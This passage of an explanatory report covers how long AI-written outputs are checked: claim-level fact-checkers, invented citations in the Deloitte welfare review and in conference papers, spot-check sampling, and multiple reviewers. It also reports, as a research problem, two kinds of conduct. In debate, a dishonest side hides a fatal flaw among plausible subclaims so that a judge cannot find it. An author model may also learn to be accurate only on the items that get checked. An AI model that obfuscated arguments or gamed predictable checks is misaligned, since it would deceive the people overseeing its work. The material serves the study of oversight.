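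The test used 621 sentences from 15 AI-written reports. PhD-level specialists labelled sentences from reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 sentences with known answers among them, 120 false and 23 true. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the false ones, depending on how many of the true ones they got right.

The specialists were much more accurate as auditors, reaching 90.9%. In this role, they compared their labels with the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers in turn, and changed a label when the checker had the stronger case. Wrong verdicts misled them in only 2.8% of cases. A person reviewing a report may therefore do better with a checker's evidence than alone. However, two of the three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour that system.

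The table compares several checkers on these labels. The paper reports accuracy, and precision and recall for supported claims. The third and fourth columns approximately convert those figures into the share of flaws caught and the false alarm rate. Every checker except the one in the last row used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Cost per claim |
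|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83% | 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | 80% | 8% | Not given |

A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it finds flaws. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, was more accurate than SAFE but accepted nearly four in five unsupported claims. A checker that accepted every claim would have been about 61% accurate. SAFE caught as many unsupported claims as the best system, but it also flagged more than half of the supported ones, which would overwhelm a human reader with false alarms.

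Checking ten claims together reduces the share of unsupported claims caught from 76% to 56%, a large loss when the goal is to find flaws. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues describe the loss from checking claims this way as minor.

At the paper's per-claim costs, checking a report with 200 claims comes to $232 one claim at a time or $42 in groups of ten. A team on a small budget might do better to check a sample of the claims thoroughly than to check all of them in groups.

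### When splitting makes checking worse

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can help a checker catch a false claim among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a statement can outweigh evidence against the third, so that a model approves the whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise found that when its system failed to split a statement with several parts, it tended to approve the statement on partial evidence.

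The rule for combining the verdicts on a claim's parts matters as much as splitting the claim. Under a majority vote, a claim with two true parts and one false part would pass. *CREDENCE* says in one place that it takes a majority vote and in another that a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. Only the second rule solves the problem the paper describes.

Splitting doesn't reliably improve the final verdict, however. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, took up the question because some earlier studies had reported gains and others losses. Other work has produced the same mixture:

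- *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. It recommends against splitting until there is a clear benefit.
- *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy on claims about numbers, mainly because some of the sub-questions concerned side issues and drew the model away from the main one.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 6 percentage points on one dataset when every part came with its own evidence. When the parts all shared the evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered F1 by about 7 points.

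The last result suggests a practical rule, which is to split a sentence only if each part will get its own search.

Extraction errors explain some of the losses. *TriQua* lists the typical ones as missing context, ambiguity, splitting too finely and changing the meaning. These errors are not very common in simple texts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) manually checked 410 claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns answers to veterinary questions, checked how a model had split 120 passages and found mostly minor problems in 11, including slight changes of meaning in five. Dense reports with many conditions per sentence may well produce more errors.

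Splitting a sentence into claims, like dividing a text into segments, also creates more chances for false alarms. If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting any true claim, regardless of the claim's size and independently of its other verdicts, splitting a true sentence into four claims raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

Splitting has no natural stopping point either. Metropolitansky and Larson note that the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains the claim that California exists. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) criticises fixed splitting rules because sentences differ in how many facts they contain, and *ElementCheck* (2026) adjusts the size of the unit to the complexity of the claim. A person checking a report can reasonably leave simple sentences whole and split only those whose parts need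 different sources.

### Checking citations

Checking a citation involves checking that the source exists and that it supports the claim. The claim may still be false, because a real source can be outdated or wrong. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, therefore instructs its judge to give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the evidence does. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support, and a source the judge couldn't obtain doesn't count as a contradiction.

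An AI system can attach a real title to the wrong authors, or a real author to an invented title, so finding the title isn't enough to confirm that a cited source exists. The reviewer should compare the authors, title, year and place of publication, then open the source and find the cited passage.

When a claim has several citations, the checker has to decide whether to assess the sources separately or together. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each source against the claim separately, so a claim that needs two sources together can look weak. *CompareDR* allows joint support, provided the judge doesn't fill in missing steps.

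Checking only citations misses every claim that lacks one, as *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out. This could matter most near the end of a report, where a summary may restate earlier findings without repeating their sources. *DEER* (2025) traces an uncited claim back to citations in earlier sentences or sections, then checks whether those sources support it. *DeepResearchEval* searches for new evidence instead, which also works for claims that never had a source.

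### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that applies automated penalties to welfare recipients. The report was 237 pages long and cost 440,000 Australian dollars, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Several of the works it cited don't exist. Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show where the main errors were:

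| Error | Pages |
|---|---|
| Invented article under the name of Carolyn Adams | 12 |
| Article by Terry Carney under a wrong title | 26, 27, 35 |
| Invented book under the name of Lisa Burton Crawford | 52, 58, 73, 75, 78, 88 |
| Second invented book under Crawford's name | 53 |
| Faulty summary of a court case | 58 |

Depth alone can't explain why Deloitte and the department both missed these errors, since the first was on page 12. A shorter companion document cited the first Crawford book in its second footnote.

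The department had looked at the footnotes before publication. On 1 July 2025 an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 corrections, nine about broken links, three about page numbers, and none about whether a source existed. The invented references had no links, so clicking every link in the report would not have exposed them.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. He told the Associated Press that he first noticed a book attributed to Crawford, a professor of constitutional law, because he had never heard of it and the title seemed outside her field. He alerted the press, and the *Australian Financial Review* sent questions on 22 August.

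Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper pointed out that the report quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Rudge considered this more serious than the invented books, because it misstated the law to the government.

In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that staff had used AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten the summary of the court case. Staff had reviewed the results and corrected some of the errors, but not all. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review processes. Another set of Department of Employment and Workplace Relations documents shows that the department had asked for the final payment of $97,587.11 back. Deloitte agreed to repay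 it.

The corrections show why a reviewer has to check both that a source exists and that it supports the claim. In its first reply, Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations of the main Crawford book with the same real book chapter, although the originals had pointed to different pages for different claims. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that the reissued version contained new citation errors, and that two academics questioned the relevance of their work to the claims it was now cited for. Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* quotes Rudge as saying that Deloitte had replaced some invented references with five or more new ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular source. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance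 Review* (2025) records another corrected version in February 2026.

The parties still disagree about one real source. The academic who contacted the newspaper said Carney's article argues against the kind of system the report used it to support, while Deloitte called the conflict largely academic and the objection misguided. Settling this requires reading the article, not just searching for its title.

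Checking footnotes by hand is unreliable. The department's files include a check of all 141 footnotes in the report. At footnotes 52, 79 and 100, the checker noticed that an Ombudsman report cited as No. 3 of 2017 was actually No. 2, but marked the same wrong number as accurate at footnotes 85 and 132. Grouping repeated references and confirming each source once would prevent such slips, though the reviewer would still have to compare the source with every claim that cites it.

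### Invented references that passed peer review

Expert reviewers miss invented references too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. It found that 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 contained at least one invented reference, a rise from 0.3% to 2.6% of papers.

Their method could work for a long report. A program extracted about 740,000 references. For those that seemed to come from two large online collections, it searched databases for the titles and flagged any without a close match. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if at least two details, such as the authors and the title, matched no reliable source.

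Only one in ten of the 2,950 flagged papers contained an invented reference, because the program often misread a title or failed to match a real one. The share rose to 77% among papers with four or more flagged references. A failed title search is therefore a reason to look more closely, and several in one document are a strong warning. But most of the affected papers had only one or two flagged references, so a reviewer who checks only a few references could easily miss the invented one.

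The true number is probably higher, because the researchers searched only for certain kinds of reference and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also caution that an invented reference doesn't prove AI wrote the paper, since authors may have copied it from a database or reference manager that already contained the error.

Two other studies found the same problem elsewhere. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. The data come from GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools and so has an interest in finding such cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At one conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 gave a real title and the right venue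 but listed only wrong authors, so searching for the title alone would not have exposed the error.

### What claim checking misses

Checking each claim in a text doesn't catch omissions, because they leave no claim to extract. FActScore measures the share of stated facts that are supported, so a report that recommends a drug and never mentions its main side effect could get a perfect score. To catch omissions, a reviewer can list what the report should cover before reading it.

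True claims can also lead to a false conclusion. After the author corrects the figure on page 41, every factual claim in the sentence about the wage subsidy is true. The sentence still suggests that the subsidy reduced unemployment in districts with a job centre, although the job centres or a growing economy could have caused the drop. The selection stage makes this harder to notice because it discards the phrase "an encouraging result", which implies that the subsidy worked. A reviewer should therefore keep a separate list of the report's conclusions and ask whether the checked claims justify each one.

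Misleading emphasis is even harder to catch. The report could give the fall in those districts a full page and a chart, and mention in half a sentence that the evaluation found no overall effect. Comparing the report with the evaluation's own summary would expose the imbalance, but checking the claims one by one would not. Checking claims this way might also miss a contradiction between two distant passages if each is supported by a source.

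Some claims have no outside evidence. DeepFact-Eval can only compare a claim with published work, so it can't confirm a figure that the AI system calculated for the report. To check such a figure, the reviewer has to rerun the calculation on the same data.

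## Choosing what to spot-check

A team may not have the time or money to check all of a long output. It can instead do a *spot check*, which means closely checking a chosen sample of claims, steps or segments. The team then has to decide how many items to check, which ones, and what to conclude if it finds nothing wrong.

### The arithmetic of random checks

Suppose an output has n items and k of them are flawed. If a team checks s items at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one flaw is

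1 − C(n − k, s) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only sound items.

In a report with 200 claims, four of them flawed, 20 random checks have a 35% chance of including a flawed claim. Raising that to 95% takes 105 checks, more than half the report. If only one claim is flawed, the chance of including it is the number of checks divided by the number of claims, so 20 checks give a 10% chance and a 95% chance takes 190 checks.

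| Claims checked (of 200) | 1 flawed | 4 flawed | 20 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 35% | 89% |
| 50 | 25% | 69% | Over 99% |
| 105 | 53% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 190 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Random checks are therefore good at detecting widespread errors and poor at finding a rare one.

The table assumes that the checker recognises every flaw in the sample. If the checker recognises only 60% of them, the chance of catching a single flaw with 20 checks falls from 10% to 6%. With four flaws, the chance of catching at least one falls from 35% to 22%. Even if this checker went through all 200 claims, it would miss a single flaw 40% of the time.

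### What a clean sample shows

A clean sample is weak evidence that an output has no flaws. If a team thinks a report of 200 claims is equally likely to contain one flaw or none, 20 clean random checks by a perfect checker lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 47%. A clean sample can also miss many flaws. If 26 of the 200 claims were flawed, 20 random checks would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

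Auditors rarely examine every transaction in a company's accounts, so they have rules for drawing conclusions from samples. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, separates two risks. A larger sample reduces *sampling risk*, the risk that the sample differs from the rest of the accounts, but not *nonsampling risk*, which includes the chance that an auditor examines a document and misses what is wrong with it.

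The standard requires auditors to project what they find onto the items they didn't check. An auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items from 1,000 would project $60,000 for the whole. Similarly, a reviewer who finds three flawed claims in a random sample of 50 from 1,000 would estimate that 60 are flawed. This estimate is rough, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 20 to 160. If the reviewer catches only 60% of the flawed claims they check, the estimate rises to 100.

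Checking a sample of a report's claims, like checking every claim, can't reveal omissions. Auditors look for unrecorded debts by sampling from somewhere the debts would appear, such as later payments. A reviewer could similarly sample items from the original request or the main sources and look for them in the report.

Manufacturers use a related method called *acceptance sampling*, in which inspectors test a random sample to decide whether to accept the whole lot. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of NIST's statistics handbook, the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The method shows whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, which is enough when a buyer can tolerate a few defective items. But a proof with one invalid step may be worthless. When the consequences of a mistake are too serious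 to accept any uncertainty, auditors' only option under PCAOB's standard is to examine everything.

### Ranking items by the value of a check

Checks are more useful on some items than on others. A simple way to compare them is

value per minute = (chance of a flaw × cost if flawed × chance that the check catches it) / minutes needed

The table applies this to four items with invented figures.

| Item | Chance of a flaw | Cost if flawed | Chance of catching it | Minutes | Value per minute |
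|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in a budget table | 5% | $20,000 | 95% | 5 | $190 |
| Safety limit in a plan | 1% | $500,000 | 90% | 30 | $150 |
| Estimate of market size | 20% | $5,000 | 50% | 60 | $8 |
| Date a company was founded | 10% | $50 | 95% | 2 | $2 |

The market estimate is the most likely to be wrong, but it ranks third because checking it is slow and a mistake would do little harm. The safety limit is probably right but still worth checking. In practice the inputs will be guesses, but here the top two items are so far ahead that even large errors in the guesses would not change the choice.

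Auditors also prioritize costly mistakes. Under the PCAOB standard, they individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could by itself be misstated by more than the tolerable amount. Harold Dodge, a pioneer of acceptance sampling whom NIST quotes, wrote in 1942 that inspection should be heavier for more important characteristics and lighter where quality is already good.

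The harm a flaw does to an argument depends on how much of the argument relies on the flawed step. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and its conclusion depends on only 12 of them. Checking those 12 would cover every step where a flaw could overturn the conclusion, whereas 12 random checks would have only a 30% chance of covering any given one of them. The reviewer needs a reliable record of how the steps depend on one another to know which 12 to check. The advantage of targeted checks follows from the arithmetic, but no study described here has measured it on real outputs.

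### Signs that the author model was unsure

A model that is uncertain about a fact may state it differently each time it answers the same question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* used this variation to score claims in factual texts about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote one answer to be scored and ten alternatives. One of the best scores measured how strongly the alternatives supported each claim on average.

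The researchers measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best method for each model and set of questions scored between 0.67 and 0.80 on single claims, but never more than about 0.72 on whole sentences. Using more than five alternatives improved the results almost not at all.

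In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of all claims were true. Among the half with the highest confidence scores, about 90% were true, so about 46% of the claims in the other half were false. A reviewer with time to check half of the claims would therefore cover about 80% of the false ones by checking those with the lowest scores, compared with about 50% by choosing at random.

The scores ranked claims better than they estimated probabilities, so they can't go straight into the formula for the value of a check. Asking models to state their own confidence worked less well than comparing alternatives. But comparing alternatives can miss a mistake that a model makes every time, because the model will look confident.

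Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared uncertainty scores with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes text. The researchers used both to look for invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers by two Llama models. When each method wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine details, the uncertainty scores caught 27% to 39% of the invented ones, compared with 68% to 72% for the best probes.

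Suppose a text contains 1,000 such details, 50 of them invented. At the best of these rates, a reviewer who follows the uncertainty scores would check about 115 details and cover 20 of the invented ones. With the probes, the reviewer would check about 131 and cover 36. A random check of 131 details would cover six or seven invented ones.

Probes need access to a model's internals, but it doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model worked almost as well on text written by another. The probes were trained to detect invented details, not false relationships between real things or faulty reasoning, although they also did well at spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems. The test labels were imperfect because they came from a model with web search, which found only 81% of the errors planted in a separate test.

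Uncertainty scores can also help with code. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.85 for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A score for a whole program can help a team choose which programs to check, but not which lines to check within them.

### Records of earlier flaws

Software companies have unusually good records of past failures. Meta uses its records to train a model that predicts how likely a code change is to cause an outage. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), which describes the model, notes that experts at Meta identify the cause of each serious incident, whereas almost all other studies infer it from later bug fixes.

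*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 10% of changes this model ranked riskiest accounted for more than 40% of outages. Only about two changes in a thousand cause an outage, so 100,000 changes would include about 200 that do. Checking the riskiest 10,000 would cover more than 80 of those, compared with about 20 for a random check of the same size. But about 99% of the flagged changes would be harmless, and up to 120 harmful ones would go unchecked.

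Finding the faulty lines within a change is harder. Liu and colleagues highlighted the parts that the risk model weighted most heavily, then compared them with the lines that experts blamed for real outages. The two top-ranked blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average, and at least one of them contained a faulty line in 54% of cases. The top ten lines, about 8% of a change, included a faulty line in 31% of cases.

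These estimates are probably rough. All but one of the reported percentages are whole multiples of 1/26, so the test may have included only 26 changes. Of the engineers' 55 responses to the tool, 48 were negative, and some complained that it highlighted routine code. The weights also don't show whether a passage made the model rate the change as more or less risky.

Teams without such a model can start with simpler signs. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Prime Video, cites earlier research in which the size and complexity of a change were the strongest predictors of defects.

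Meta also uses its risk scores to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these scores with fixed rules, an AI reviewer and the track record of whatever produced the change. For example, changes from one of Meta's AI coding tools qualify only if the instructions behind them have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and few of the resulting changes had to be undone. If that record is good, the half of those changes with the lowest risk scores can qualify, compared with a default of 5% for code written by people.

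The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers later undid these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. This suggests that the system succeeds in selecting low-risk changes. Because of that selection, the comparison doesn't show that automated review is as good as human review.

For each confirmed flaw, a team that reviews AI-written reports could simply record which model wrote the report, the type of flaw and the section it was in. If half of last year's flaws were in cost tables, the team should aim more of this year's checks at cost tables.

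### Depths where the reviewer is weak

Planting flaws in outputs and measuring how many a reviewer catches can show where a spot check would add most to an earlier review. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of flaws in the first third of an output and 40% in the last third, and so misses 30% and 60% respectively. If each third has the same number of flaws, a random check in the last third is twice as likely to hit a missed flaw as one in the first third.

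Several automated judges were worst at finding flaws in the middle of an output, so the end isn't always where the review is weakest. The spot check also has to use a different reviewer or method, because the same judge with the same prompt is likely to miss the same flaws again.

### Why some checks should stay random

Targeted checks find more flaws per hour, but they depend on the team judging risk correctly. If a team never checks the items it considers safe, it will miss any flaws in them. The team also can't use targeted results to estimate the error rate for the rest of the output, because it chose those items for being unusual. If developers train an author model on the results of predictable checks, the model may learn to be accurate only on the kinds of items that get checked.

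Under the PCAOB standard, auditors can combine the two approaches by setting aside some items to examine in full, then sampling from the rest so that every remaining item could be selected. Suppose a team checks all 20 high-risk claims in a report of 200 and finds three flawed. It then checks 30 of the other 180 at random and finds one flawed. One in 30 projects to six in 180, and adding the three high-risk flaws gives an estimate of nine flawed claims in the whole report. Applying the combined rate of 4 in 50 to the whole report would have given a higher estimate, 16, because high-risk claims are overrepresented among those checked.

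Random selection works best with a numbered list and a random number generator, since a person choosing without them may favour the easiest pages to check. Drawing the same number of items from each third of the output ensures that late pages are checked too. The standard leaves the balance between targeted and sampled items to the auditor's judgment. A team with few past results has reason to make more of its checks random, because its targeting rules are still mostly guesses.

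### Proofs that a few random checks can test

In theory, a checker can expose any false proof by reading a few randomly chosen symbols, provided that the author writes the proof in a special form called a *probabilistically checkable proof*. The PCP theorem shows that any formal mathematical proof can be written in this form. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects a false one with 99% probability. The number of symbols it reads stays the same however long the proof is.

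These proofs work by spreading every mistake across the whole text. In a simple example, the author encodes a message of 0s and 1s by going through every possible selection of its digits and writing 1 if the selection contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A message of three digits has eight possible selections, including the empty one, so 101 becomes 01011010 and 100 becomes 00001111. Changing only the last digit of the message therefore changes four of the eight digits in its encoding.

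Any two different messages have encodings that differ in exactly half of their digits, however long the messages are. Comparing two encodings at one random digit therefore has a 50% chance of showing that they differ, and comparing them at seven independently chosen digits has a chance of 1 − 0.5^7, or about 99%. A real checker must also do two harder things: test whether the text is a proper encoding, and test whether the encoded proof follows the rules of logic. Encodings in this code also double in length with each digit added to the message, so the theorem relies on more compact codes.

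Ordinary prose has no such redundancy. If someone changes 3.4 million to 4.3 million on page 28 of a report, no other sentence changes, and a reviewer who checks s of the report's n sentences at random has only an s/n chance of including the altered one. The reviewer can't simply convert the report into a redundant form, because the conversion requires a complete formal proof, and anyone who has one can usually let a computer check every step. The conversion also doesn't apply to claims about the world, such as a budget figure.

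Authors can build in a little redundancy, for instance by giving both the rows and the total of a table, or by estimating the same quantity from two independent sources. A mistake in one then visibly conflicts with the other. Copying a figure into the summary doesn't help, because the copy repeats any mistake.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

Targeting helps little when nobody can tell which steps are suspect, even if everyone knows that one is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Barnes and Christiano were testing *debate*, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two debaters defend different answers and a human judge picks the winner. An honest debater was supposed to point to the bad step in a long dishonest argument, so the judge would have to check only that step.

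In trials with human debaters, mostly on physics questions, the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They did this by adding many plausible subclaims, each with roughly an even chance of being true if the overall answer was wrong. With enough subclaims, some were probably false, but neither debater knew which.

For example, a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains none. The test shows that at least one assertion is false, but identifying a false one would help to find a factor, and for large enough numbers no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If the judge checks a small range at random, it will almost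 certainly contain no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the judge could see that one side's argument is much harder to check than the other's. The dishonest physics arguments were more troubling because honest ones looked much the same. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half of each was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step. Even 99% may not be enough, because if an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

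Their conclusion fits the odds of finding a flaw through random checks. A judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. This requires the argument to be short enough, or to be one that only many flaws would overturn.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side can win without finding the flaw:

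1. The *prover* answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points for showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong and in which direction, and the number of points depends on the size of the error.

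Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing, although nobody has found the false subclaim.

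The main theorem shows that, on average over many questions, an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's score low without using much more computing power than the prover. For an honest prover to win, it must also know the right answers to its own subclaims, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

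For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to undo that majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all 40 of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 40. If one subclaim at random is wrong, each has only a 1 in 40 chance of being the wrong one, but the argument always fails. The least stable arguments are therefore long ones in which every step is necessary.

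Instability greatly weakens the reward for honesty. An honest prover is guaranteed a score of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol may reject a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

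The estimator's work can also grow quickly. The proven upper limit on it rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists whether this limit can be lowered as an open problem.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the mistake. There is little experimental evidence on how serious obfuscation is in practice. Irving has written that experiments since the original work on debate were too weak to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hope to see more trials with people and more test data designed to reveal it.

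Reviewers can use part of the idea without running a debate. A programmer who distrusts a large code change but can't find a bug can withhold approval, say which parts seem doubtful, and ask for tests of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that whoever wrote the code then has to supply enough reliable tests to show that the code is likely to work, even if no single test is convincing.

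## Combining several reviews and deciding when to stop

When one review misses many flaws, the obvious response is to run another. Suppose each pass has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the other passes. The chance that at least one of n passes finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^n

If each review pass independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one pass finds it is 51% for two passes, 76% for four and 94% for eight. A rate of 30% is realistic for an AI reviewer on difficult material, since the best system in the *ProReviewer* test found 27% of the planted errors.

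Real gains are usually smaller. In Barkallah and colleagues' test on mathematics papers, eight runs still left about 40% of the known errors uncaught.

### Why repetition finds less than the formula predicts

The formula treats every flaw as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that an output has 30 flaws, and that each pass has a 55% chance of finding each of 15 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 15 hard ones. The average is still 30%, but later passes add much less:

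| Passes | Share found if all flaws are equally hard | Share found if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% |
| 16 | Over 99% | 78% |

In the second case, eight passes find nearly all of the easy flaws and about five of the hard ones. Ten flaws remain, yet a ninth pass would find nothing new about 60% of the time. A pass that finds nothing new is therefore weak evidence that an output is sound. Deep flaws may well be among the hard ones, because recognising them often requires more of the earlier text.

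Repeating a review also can't supply information the reviewer lacks. In an early test, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), GPT-4 reviewed 13 short papers that each contained an error. Pooling several answers to several prompts exposed seven of the errors. The other six papers left out the full proof of the false claim, so the model had no faulty step to find.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges that choose the better of two answers. They converted n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

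n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Ten judges built from five small models had a ρ of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

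Kohli (2026) found a similar overlap in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the 51 items may have been ambiguous.

Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost as much overlap between companies as within a single company. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one of two datasets, though, the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than the majority vote of the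 three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

These studies measured votes on short items, not flaws found in long outputs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on each of 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority was correct on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Majority voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A team reviewing a long output can keep an objection that only one pass raised and check it against the text, so rejecting on any confirmed flaw works better than a majority vote.

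The team should pool the reviewers' comments as well as their verdicts. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a Claude Haiku model on a high effort setting named the defect in 16 of the 28 wrong code changes it accepted. The model in the *ProReviewer* test also sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

### A fresh session

The cheapest way to vary a review is to start a new session, so that the model doesn't see the conversation in which it wrote the text. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. It then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs of each:

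| Review | What the model saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The text and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

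The new session's only clear advantage was over a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the single review had slightly higher recall.

An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, but this came from the first run, in which the new session's F1 was 37%. In the next two runs it was 25% and 24%. Song also excluded one run of single same-session reviews because its records could not be verified. Including that run would have made all three differences statistically significant, so the claim of an advantage over all three alternatives depends on those doubtful records.

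Song didn't test the differences by severity or type of error, such as the new session's 40% recall on critical errors against 32% for the first same-session review. Language also complicates the comparison, because the model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its new-session reviews in English, and the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors.

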